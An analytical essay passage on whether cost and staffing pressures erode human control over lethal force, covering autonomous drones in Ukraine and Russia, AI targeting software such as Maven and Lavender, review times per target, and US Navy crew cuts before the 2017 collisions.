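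The other official position is that existing rules already cover these weapons. When Hicks announced Replicator, she promised that the Pentagon would keep to its responsible approach to autonomous systems. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that officials insisted humans would always be in control, while experts expected people to end up in supervisory roles. The officials have a point, because a $4,500 drone needs a legal review just as a Reaper does, and the directive has no exemption for cheap weapons. A fast programme can also make review compulsory. Under Drone Dominance, every lethal payload needed either approval from a joint safety board or an approved waiver before the second Gauntlet.

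Both positions can be correct. Officials review each type of weapon, and the review does not depend on how many the Pentagon then buys. That is reasonable for questions like whether a fuze is safe to handle. But the number of drones per person can change after the review, as in the earlier example of the swarm that went from four drones per person to twenty.

Fast updates make it more likely that one person will control more drones without a senior review of the change. West's prepared testimony describes winning companies working with frontline units and revising their products weekly or monthly. One of those revisions could let a controller fly four drones, and it could reach a unit without a senior review if the drones count as semi-autonomous.

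Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told the same hearing that Congress should set the limits and that private companies should not decide the rules. The new command needs legislation to become a full combatant command, and members could use that legislation to require it to set and test a maximum ratio for each weapon. They may have less leverage than this suggests, because the November memo says that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

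## Drone crews in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a harder test of the argument from cost than any American programme. Both armies use cheap drones in huge numbers, and Ukraine is badly short of soldiers. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that drones carry out more than 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* puts the share nearer 80 per cent on both sides and says that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a Ukrainian front line increasingly held by machines.

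### Several people for one drone

The typical attack drone is a small first-person-view (FPV) drone. Its pilot watches live video from its camera and steers it into the target, where it explodes. According to CSIS, a typical strike mission on either side needs a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. A strike by one drone on one target therefore takes three to six people.

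For most of the war, each drone has had more than one operator, whereas critics worry about one operator controlling 20 vehicles. The crew also splits the decision, because the pilot flies and someone else gives the order. The protection this gives depends on how many crews each commander is watching.

Ukraine's experience counts against a simple version of the argument that budget pressure will erode human control. For years Ukraine had cheap drones and too few people, yet it still assigned a whole crew to each drone. A first-person-view (FPV) drone needs steering until it hits, so a pilot who looked away to fly a second one would probably have crashed the first.

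### Jamming, people and money

Three pressures now push both armies towards automation. The first is jamming. A pilot controls an ordinary FPV drone by radio, and an enemy transmitter can overpower the signal. Hills, distance and the curve of the earth can also cut it off.

The second is the shortage of people, which an army can address by protecting its pilots or by using automation to need fewer of them. Andrii Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, told AFP that the main purpose of drone swarms is to save the lives of Ukrainian service members, according to Malay Mail's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?* (2026). Moving pilots from a trench to an office in Kyiv would protect them without reducing supervision. But the founder of Swarmer, a company that makes swarm software, told dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, that some operators fear commanders will throw them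 into the trenches once drones can do their jobs.

Money is the third pressure, and it partly favours keeping the pilot. Andrii Chulyk, who runs the drone technology company Sine Engineering, estimates that an AI drone that can find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. A piloted night FPV drone with software that holds on to a chosen target costs about $700, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. On these figures, the AI drone saves money only if it does the work of three to five piloted ones. Chulyk's company, which has a commercial interest in autonomy, argues that one AI drone can replace up to ten cheaper drones in hard missions.

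### Guidance after the pilot picks a target

The first step beyond manual flight is terminal guidance, in which software flies the last stretch. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone of foam and plywood, has a basic version. As described in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), the operator locks on to a target in the camera picture, and the onboard computer then follows that patch of contrast and movement and corrects the drone's course. If jamming cuts the link, the drone carries on without the operator.

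A person still selects the target and can presumably call off the attack while the radio link works, but nobody can once it fails. If a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its link 500 metres from the target (invented figures), nobody can call it off for the last 18 seconds. In that time a soldier could surrender or a child could run to the truck. The Molniya's software would not detect either event, because it follows the target without identifying it as a truck.

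Every mass-produced Molniya variant already has this feature, and Bondar cites reports of about 2,200 launches of one variant in September 2025 alone. Ukraine used a more capable form in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could keep adjusting their course after losing the signal and could prioritise targets by themselves. Bombers parked on a military airfield are about the strongest case for letting an operator make one judgment for several targets.

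Terminal guidance saves a lot of labour even though each pilot still flies one drone at a time. The Decoder, citing CSIS, reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of FPVs that hit from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A crew flies almost seven drones per hit at 15 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. If a crew of four spends half an hour on each flight (also invented), the labour per hit falls from about 13 person-hours to under three. An army short of pilots therefore gets most of the labour savings it needs while a person still picks every target.

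Claims about machine skill in this phase may be unreliable. The Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero credited its Lancet drone with hitting a fast Ukrainian sea drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's.

### Software that finds the target

The next step is automatic target recognition, in which software marks objects it classifies as vehicles or soldiers. The Decoder reports that it has a range of up to two kilometres and that humans still make all attack decisions.

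The step changes what the pilot contributes, though it looks modest because the pilot still decides whether to fire. A pilot who finds a truck unaided has usually watched it for a while, whereas one who is shown a box drawn around a truck starts from the machine's identification. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people soon stop checking a machine that is usually right.

Removing human control hardly matters when the target is another drone, because a false alarm would usually just waste an interceptor. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module that scans the sky for Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, and marks them at twice the distance a person could see them. A manager there expects Ukrainian makers to field fully automatic Shahed interceptors by the end of 2026, Euromaidan Press reports. If the same software were aimed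 at a road, a false alarm could kill people.

### One pilot, several drones

One person clearly gets more weapons only at the third step. Heavy bomber drones, which drop munitions and return, can have targets 35 to 60 kilometres away, more than 25 minutes' flight each way. The journey largely wastes a pilot's attention, so Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, now uses route-planning software to fly up to five bombers for one pilot, who connects to each for a few minutes to line up its strike.

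The fan-out formula gives a rough idea of whether five bombers are too many for one pilot. If a bomber flies alone for 50 minutes and then needs four minutes of the pilot's time (the four is an invented figure), one pilot could in theory run 50/4 + 1, or about 13. Five bombers would keep the pilot busy for 20 minutes in every 54, or 37 per cent of the time, well below the 70 per cent at which performance tends to suffer. So if the bombers arrive one after another, the 1:5 ratio need not take any time away from judging targets. In a mass raid, all five may arrive together, and the last would then wait 16 minutes over enemy territory, giving the pilot a strong reason to hurry.

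Cargo flights work the same way. *Multi-drone control* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, November 2026) describes an operator who marks an area on a map and lets software plan routes for a group of drones. The operator switches between drones with a click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. One of the first battalions to use the system doubled its deliveries within a month. Demand for autonomy is also strongest in tasks that do not directly kill anyone. Chulyk estimates that 70 to 80 per cent of it is in reconnaissance, where a drone can fly itself to a lookout point and the pilot only has to turn the camera.

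Swarmer's software goes further by letting drones coordinate with one another during an attack. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal account of how units use it. A planner, a navigator and an operator do work that used to take nine people. They typically launch three drones, though other units have sent up to eight at once and testers have tried 25.

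| Arrangement | People | Drones | Drones per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional crews | 9 | 3 (assumed) | 0.3 |
| Swarmer, typical mission | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Swarmer, largest reported in combat | 3 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Swarmer, largest test | 3 | 25 | 8.3 |

The typical swarm has three drones and a crew of three, but only one crew member decides on strikes. In a common arrangement, one drone scouts and the other two carry up to 25 small bombs each. The operator sets the search zone, orders attacks on targets marked in the scout's video, and can abort the mission. Software determines when each bomber drops its bombs. One person's orders can therefore cover up to 50 bombs, so the number of people in the crew is a poor guide to how much each decision covers.

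Swarmer's American chief executive, Alex Fink, says in Malay Mail that either the software brings the drones to an area and pilots take over to attack, or operators choose the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. He says the technology is not ready to decide "what's a valid target" and that the company wants humans to decide.

How much of this happens is uncertain. Swarmer's founder told Defense One in 2025 that front-line users had completed more than 70,000 operations with its software, while an officer in the Ukrainska Pravda account said his unit had used the system just over 100 times. It would take about 700 such units to reach the founder's total, so he was probably counting much besides swarm attacks. Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, said in May 2026 that swarms were still being tested. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*,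 from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that nobody has used them "on any meaningful scale" in Ukraine. Public evidence indicates that some units regularly use small groups of drones, but not that one soldier controls anything close to a hundred armed drones.

Automation doesn't always reduce the number of people needed. Yevhen Lesin, of a Ukrainian drone brigade, told the outlet Oboronka that launching interceptors automatically from ground robots takes more people.

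### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukraine's military intelligence announced in June 2025 that its key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets", as Hubina reports in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). If that is right, software selects the target, and a person can stop the attack only if the drone has a radio.

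The physical evidence on this point is fairly good. Drones that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, and United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, says operators could take manual control through a Ukrainian SIM card. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communication, according to Bondar, so an operator could not have recalled them.

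A drone with no modem might select its own target, or it might just fly to a fixed point and explode. The evidence that this drone selects targets is its powerful Nvidia processor, the image-recognition software that reportedly runs on it, and behaviour seen from the ground. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has good access to the wreckage but also has reason to portray Russian weapons as reckless.

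The drones' behaviour is the weakest evidence that they act autonomously. In the best-known incident, in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so a person may have redirected them, and a witness on the ground could not have told the difference. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI incident database entry based on press reports, covers attacks that injured people at a market. The entry dates from September, after the last reported recovery of a V2U with a modem and before the first recovery of one without. Bondar also suggests that V2Us recognise each other by markings painted on their wings, but calls this an inference.

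Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar co-wrote, is less consistent. It states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The first statement seems to use a stricter standard, which expects a drone to plan its own mission as well as choose what to hit. The looser standard is the relevant one for human control, and a V2U without a modem probably meets it.

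### Rules in Kyiv and Moscow

Ukraine may also have used fully autonomous drones to kill soldiers on one occasion. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that in mid-2024 a group of ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them with no human involved in the decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) repeats the claim but notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it, so it is weak evidence.

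The same article says that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of intercepting a target and officially fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. The prohibition seems to conflict with practice. Software that tracks a target and steers the final approach is on sale for ordinary Ukrainian FPVs, and Swarmer's second way of working leaves the strike to the drones. Either the rule is narrower than the article suggests, perhaps covering only the choice of target, or units ignore it.

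No public case shows a Ukrainian rule stopping a more autonomous weapon. Fink said humans choose Swarmer's targets because the technology could not yet be trusted. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads The Fourth Law, told AFP that the company was working on "massively scalable full autonomy" and compared the race to the Manhattan Project. He would be unlikely to talk that way if he expected the law to forbid the product.

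Russia's rules look weaker still. A draft AI law that the government published in March 2026 exempts defence and security, and would not take effect until September 2027. Russia and Ukraine have both joined the 1977 Protocol, so both must review new weapons and take feasible precautions in attack. Bondar reports that Russia kept developing the V2U despite the civilian casualties it caused.

### Civilians hunted by pilots

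Pilots in full control of their drones have also killed civilians on purpose. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity in and around the city of Kherson. Their drone operators used live video to follow civilians on foot and in cars, and dropped explosives on them. The practice continues. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes small drones stalking "civilians on their way to work".

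Those pilots met every test in the debate over human control. Each flew one drone and had a clear picture, time to look and the power to turn away, so a limit on drones per operator would have saved nobody. A machine would not hunt people out of cruelty, as supporters of autonomy sometimes argue, but a commander who wants civilians dead could still send machines to a street full of people.

The Kherson attacks are therefore strong evidence that human control is not enough, but they do little to show that it is unnecessary. Human control also leaves evidence for investigators. The UN's investigators could use videos of the attacks that Russian channels had posted online, and could ask who had flown the drones and who had given the orders. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone with no data link may leave no operator's log and no video. If a V2U hit a market, a prosecutor would have to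 work out from the wreckage whether anyone had chosen the market as a target.

### Jamming or staffing

Jamming and the shortage of pilots have had different effects, and the steps towards autonomy line up with them fairly well.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Who can stop the attack | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV under manual control | Pilot and commander | Pilot, while the link works | None |
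| Drone with terminal guidance | Pilot | Pilot, until the link fails | Jamming |
| Five bombers with one pilot | Pilot, one strike at a time | Pilot | Staffing |
| Swarmer group | Operator | Operator | Staffing, and partly jamming |
| V2U without a modem | Software, by Ukrainian accounts | Nobody | Jamming |

Jamming explains the loss of human control over drone attacks in Ukraine better than the shortage of pilots does. People can't stop an attack when the radio link fails or when designers have removed it. The pilot shortage has so far reduced human control much less, because units have mostly automated the flight to the target and kept a person in control for the last few minutes.

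Comparing the two armies also suggests that understaffing is not the main cause. Russia has more soldiers than Ukraine, yet it appears to have gone further in removing people from the decision to use lethal force. The comparison is imperfect because Ukraine depends on Western governments that care about human control, while Russia answers to no one on the issue.

Jamming does not make the loss of human control inevitable either. A fibre-optic drone trails a cable that carries the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot keeps the video feed until impact. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones rose from about a fifth of those in use in Ukraine's National Guard to 70 per cent. They do not reduce the number of pilots needed, so a force that mainly wanted to save on people would probably not have chosen them. The cable adds weight and reduces payload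 and endurance, which is why terminal guidance suits the longer-range Molniya better. But over short distances, the National Guard has countered jamming while keeping pilots in control. Russia has also found a way to keep long-range drones in contact, using mesh networks in which each drone relays signals for the others.

Jamming and the shortage of pilots may combine. Engineers write terminal guidance to beat jamming, but once a drone can finish an attack alone, its pilot no longer has to watch it do so. The pilot of five bombers could lock one on to a target, let the software finish the attack and move on to the next drone, and a short-staffed commander would see little reason to object. Units would then be using software built to counter jamming to make up for a shortage of pilots. One sign of this change would be units letting software choose targets for drones whose links still work,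 since jamming couldn't be the reason.

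## Approving more targets with fewer people

In a large air campaign, people in offices called targeting cells choose most of the targets before any pilot or drone operator sees them. If new software lets a cell approve ten times as many targets with the same staff, human control can weaken there even though every aircraft keeps a full crew.

### How a targeting cell works

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the targeting sequence that US Army units practise. Staff find possible targets, identify and locate them, and discard any they may not lawfully attack. They rank the rest, assign each to a unit that can hit it, and give the order to fire. Afterwards, analysts examine the damage.

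Much of this work is searching and copying. The parts that need a person's judgment are deciding whether the object is what the analysts think it is, whether an attack would be lawful given who is nearby, and whether to order it.

The Pentagon's main software for this work is the Maven Smart System, built largely by Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target. A user picks one, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. Staff used to move that information by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

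### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency comes from exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members" and is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history.

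Probasco's team studied how the Army and its suppliers had built Maven. They interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. Many of those interviewed had helped build the system and were proud of it. The published study does not define "performance" or give the number of targets, time per target or error rate for either cell. It also does not make clear whether all 2,000 people worked on targets or some only supported those who did.

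The corps was also firing at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that Maven saves a lot of labour in finding targets and passing them on, but it provides very little evidence of how well 20 people can judge the targets they approve.

In one case, soldiers do seem to have exercised real judgment, switching off the image-recognition software when they noticed it had become less accurate. They could do this because they had worked with its developers for months and knew how it failed. Their caution was justified. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Maven has improved a lot since then.

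Army leaders hope to go much faster, making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A single commander who had to approve them all would have 3.6 seconds for each.

### Lavender

The most serious allegation of hurried approval concerns Gaza. *Lavender*, Abraham's (2024) investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, reported that the Israeli army used an AI program of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. According to the investigation, officers early in the war had sweeping approval to adopt the program's lists without having to check why it had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were unnamed. By its summary, they claimed that the program had marked 37,000 people and was about 90 per cent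 accurate.

The widely quoted figure of 20 seconds per target comes from one of Abraham's sources. This source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and reported normally spending about that long on a target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying in a statement quoted by IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described its software as information management tools that help analysts. The denial may conflict with Abraham's account less than it appears to. A program that gathers data on a person and assigns a score is an information tool if an analyst then investigates, but it effectively picks the target if the analyst only checks the person's sex.

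Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says the organisation has documented Israel's use of four digital tools in Gaza that rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. It also lists Lavender among Israel's systems for classifying people or objects. This makes it hard to dismiss the programs as an invention, but the 20-second figure still rests on one person's description of their own routine.

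If the reported figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly, and checking their sex would have caught hardly any of them. Checking all 37,000 at 20 seconds each would take one officer 206 hours. Spending a full hour on each name would take 100 officers about 46 eight-hour days. That is a lot of skilled labour, but an army at war for many months could probably have found it. A shortage of staff therefore does not seem to explain the 20-second checks well. Commanders who wanted targets quickly apparently decided that such checks were enough.

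### The pace of strikes in Iran

The public record of the 2026 US campaign against Iran gives the number of targets but not the number of people who reviewed them. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, ten times what was possible before the system existed.

In a court statement described in C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the AI model Grok helped US forces deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets in the first four days, or one target every 2.9 minutes. The government filed the statement to defend a power plant that supplies Grok's maker, so Stanley had a reason to emphasise the model's usefulness. He did not explain in it what operators did with Grok. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee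 Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* suggests that members of Congress may know little more.

Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets "in just weeks". In the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, by contrast, "scaling operations meant scaling people". Stanley did not say how many people had approved those targets.

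Without that number, outsiders can only calculate how much time different numbers of reviewers would have had:

time per target = reviewers on duty × hours worked / targets

| Pace | 1 reviewer | 10 reviewers | 20 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, first day: 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 29 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Iran, first four days: 2,000 targets in 96 hours | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 58 minutes | 4 hours 48 minutes |
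| Army goal: 1,000 decisions in an hour | 3.6 seconds | 36 seconds | 72 seconds | 6 minutes |

A thousand targets a day could therefore be reviewed carefully or hardly at all. The averages can also hide a bottleneck. If 20 people are on duty but only one is a lawyer, and every target needs legal advice, the lawyer has 86 seconds per target, no matter how many analysts there are.

The true figures may be better than the table suggests, for two reasons. Planners usually prepare lists of fixed targets before a war, so people may have reviewed many of the first day's targets weeks earlier. The court statement also counts one munition for each target, so a "target" may often have been a single point to hit, and fifty such points on one airfield might need only one judgment about civilians. But early review helps only if somebody checks again before the attack, as the school in Minab showed.

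Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified on 16 September 2026 at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a congressional hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports her statement that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time to prevent harm, and said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software.

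Mysyshyn cited Ukraine as evidence, where AI has cut decisions from hours to minutes. Such figures need care, because the time from detection to strike differs from the time a person spends thinking. If a request once waited two days in inboxes and received ten minutes of attention, software could remove the wait without shortening the review. Stanley's claim that Maven cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" is more worrying, since nobody can review a target in a few seconds. But according to the same testimony, the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours, so the "seconds" may refer to only one step.

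### What the minutes must cover

The law does not specify how long a person must spend reviewing a target. But Human Rights Watch argues that the duties to verify targets and limit harm to civilians assume a decision-maker who has the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgment.

For a building that analysts have listed as a barracks, a reviewer might spend four minutes finding out how old the information is and looking for a newer image. Five more minutes could go on signs of civilian use, such as a playground or a separate entrance, and four on estimating who would be hurt by the planned weapon and whether a smaller one or a night attack would hurt fewer. With two minutes to decide, the review takes 15 minutes. (All these times are invented, and a crowded street could need far longer.)

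Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, which keeps between ten and eleven people busy around the clock. If reviewers should be busy only 70 per cent of the time, the cell needs 15 on duty. With five people to cover each seat, it needs 75 reviewers. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost about $11 million a year. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion program for fiscal 2027, according to CSIS, about 200 times as much.

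Cost is therefore a poor reason to skip a 15-minute review, even at the pace of the first day in Iran. Training 75 good reviewers is harder than paying them, but it would have been easier if the Pentagon had kept its civilian harm staff. A 15-minute review also doesn't guarantee good judgment, since the teams behind the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes had hours and still killed civilians.

### Whether software leaves more time for judgment

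Maven's supporters reply that it removes clerical work, so people have more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in an interview that CSIS quotes that before the software existed, staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it.

If Cukor is right, an analyst working an eight-hour shift spent only about 14 minutes of it on analysis. Software that did all the gathering would free the whole shift for analysis, about 33 times as much time. Software can also examine material that nobody would otherwise see. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

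How much of the gain reaches each target depends on what commanders do with the time saved. The time for judgment per target is

staff hours × share of time spent on judgment / targets

The table takes Cukor's figures at face value and assumes that software does all the gathering.

| What commanders do with the saved time | Targets per staff member, compared with before | Time for judgment per target, compared with before |
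|---|---|---|
| Keep the same staff and the same number of targets | The same | 33 times as long |
| Strike ten times as many targets with the same staff | 10 times | 3.3 times as long |
| Strike fifty times as many with the same staff | 50 times | Two-thirds as long |
| Strike the same number with a hundredth of the staff | 100 times | One-third as long |

The second row uses the tenfold increase claimed for Maven in Iran. The third uses the further fivefold increase in speed that an anonymous official attributes to language models, a claim CSIS takes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The last uses the 18th Airborne's 20 people, compared with 2,000. On these figures from Maven's supporters, the tenfold increase could leave people more time to judge each target than before, but the most celebrated staff saving, the 18th Airborne's, would leave them less.

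The reply therefore holds only if commanders don't use all the saved time to approve more targets or cut staff. They can use some of it and still leave more time to judge each target, as long as the number of targets per person grows by a smaller proportion than the share of time available for judgment.

Even the favourable rows are optimistic. Cukor's percentages come from a remark in an interview, not a measurement. Some of the old clerical work also served as a check, because an analyst copying a target from one system to another could notice that the two disagreed. If one screen now shows a single merged answer, somebody has to look for such conflicts deliberately, and people tend to stop looking when software is usually right.

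The Pentagon seems to be using much of the saved time to handle more targets. Stanley reports that four times as many people used its AI during the Iran campaign and that they consumed eight times as much AI data each day, or twice as much per user. Not all of those users review targets, and data is only a rough measure of work. But officials advertise more strikes, shorter timelines and smaller staffs as successes, and they have published no figure for how much longer a person now looks at each target. According to Human Rights Watch, Britain has similarly presented its prototype targeting system, Project ASGARD, as a way to double the army's lethality by cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

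Militaries have reason to want speed. A crew that finds a missile launcher preparing to fire may have only minutes to act, and people could die if it waits. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired general David Deptula, who wrote the Air Force's 2009 drone briefing, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use against an opponent like China, given the pace and scale of such a war.

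That argument is strong for launchers but weak for fixed buildings, especially since the United States and Israel chose the day they attacked Iran. Human Rights Watch rejects self-imposed time pressure as an excuse for skipping precautions. A surprise attack on many sites at once can prevent the enemy from moving equipment or shooting back, but a planner who wants to hit 1,000 targets on the first day can take longer to prepare or bring in more reviewers.

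### Rules for the office

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons and was not written for software like Maven, which proposes targets that a person then approves. A defence official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. Both statements could be true even if an officer had only 3.6 seconds to decide on a target.

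The House version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst calls this a "big change". *Defining Autonomy*, the CSIS paper on software and drones, would instead count targeting software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software that waits for a person to click would stay outside that definition, even if the person clicked almost immediately.

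NOTUS reports that the Senate version would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military plans attacks with AI, but does not describe that judgment. Just Security compared six Senate bills on military AI and found that they do not specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs. A letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, is more specific. It calls for Congress to require that the person who approves a target has "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

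A bipartisan House bill from July 2026 takes a more practical approach. For five years, commanders would have to verify every AI-generated target with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Someone would have to do this extra check for each target, which would limit the pace somewhat. But an old database that lists a school as a military building would satisfy the rule, so the bill would also need to set a limit on how old the source can be.

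Congress could learn much of what it needs to know without first agreeing on a minimum review time. Software that passes each target from one person to the next can record when a reviewer opened it, which images they looked at, and when they approved or refused it. The armed services committees could use a yearly report of those times and refusals, classified if necessary, to tell whether a cell of 20 people was judging its targets or only clicking through them.

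## US Navy crew cuts and the 2017 collisions

Software that lets 20 people do the targeting work of 2,000 is too new for anyone to know how such a team performs after ten years. The US Navy has a longer record of cutting staff to save money. From 2001 it reduced its warship crews but kept its rules on safe navigation, training and staffing in force. In 2017 two of its destroyers collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died.

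### Optimal manning

According to the GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010), the Navy's "optimal manning" policy began in October 2001 with trials on a cruiser and a destroyer. Officials looked for duties they could drop, merge or hand to technology. They stopped posting lookouts on the left and right sides of the ship in ordinary conditions at sea, and gave one sailor tasks that had occupied several. In March 2004 the Navy applied the results to its other cruisers and destroyers.

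These reductions at least rested on trials, but a second set of reductions came from changing a formula. The Navy calculates how many sailors a ship needs with a computer model. In simplified form, the model works like this:

sailors needed = weekly hours of work × (1 + allowance for lost time) / weekly hours per sailor

In February 2002 officials raised the standard working week from 67 hours to 70 and cut one allowance from 20 per cent to between 2 and 8 per cent. With the allowance at 8 per cent, the number of sailors required for 1,000 hours of work fell from 17.9 (1,000 × 1.2 / 67) to 15.4 (1,000 × 1.08 / 70), a cut of 14 per cent.

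The Navy's own instructions required evidence for such changes, such as a study of the jobs involved, and the GAO found none. Officials said they had wanted to reduce the calculated requirement to the number of posts already funded, because ships had long managed with fewer sailors than the model required. They also cited a 2001 study of working hours, but the study covered only one ship and warned against using its results to lengthen the workweek on others. The Navy kept the new figures after its auditors objected in 2005.

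| Enlisted sailors on an average destroyer | 2001 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Required by the model | 324 | 259 |
| Funded posts | 292 | 251 |
| Assigned to the ship | 290 | 240 |
| Assigned, as a share of the requirement | 90% | 93% |

The average destroyer lost 50 sailors, about a sixth of its enlisted crew, but an official who checked only the Navy's own staffing measure (the last row) would have seen an improvement.

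The Navy cut training at the same time. In 2003 it replaced a six-month course for new officers with computer discs to study aboard ship. Officials estimated that this saved about $50 million a year. Leaders on the 11 ships the GAO visited said that newcomers taught by computer needed more instruction on the job, and that the smaller crews had fewer people to give it.

### Longer hours and higher repair bills

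Cutting crews saved little money. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton 2017), GAO testimony to the Senate, compared annual costs per ship at the start of optimal manning with those in fiscal 2015. Personnel costs had fallen by $0.6 million per destroyer, while maintenance costs had risen by $9.3 million. The GAO concluded that smaller crews had let the ships' condition decline, and that the resulting costs outweighed the savings. Some of the extra maintenance probably reflects older ships and heavier use, and the personnel saving had been larger before the Navy began to restore crews, but the rise in maintenance costs was still about 15 times the 2015 saving.

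Sailors made up for missing colleagues by working longer. A Navy study in 2014 found that they were on duty 108 hours a week instead of the standard 81, which left less than nine hours a day for sleep, meals and everything else. They spent 90 hours on productive work, instead of the planned 70. At that rate, the 240 sailors on the average destroyer in 2009 would do the work of 309 people working 70 hours each, close to the 324 required under the model in 2001.

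For years there was little warning in the accident record. The GAO counted one serious mishap on cruisers and destroyers in 2001, seven in 2006, three each in 2007 and 2008, and seven in 2009, and found no definite trend in such small numbers. The crew cuts did slow some work. Destroyer crews said they could once take on supplies at sea through two stations at a time but could now run only one, so they spent longer in a dangerous manoeuvre alongside another ship.

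A review led by Phillip Balisle, a retired vice admiral, concluded that optimal manning and other cost-cutting measures had directly contributed to a decline in readiness. The Navy returned to its earlier staffing practices in 2013 and spent money from 2014 to 2016 on filling crew positions on its ships. Optimal manning had officially ended about four years before the collisions, so it could have contributed to them only through its lasting effects.

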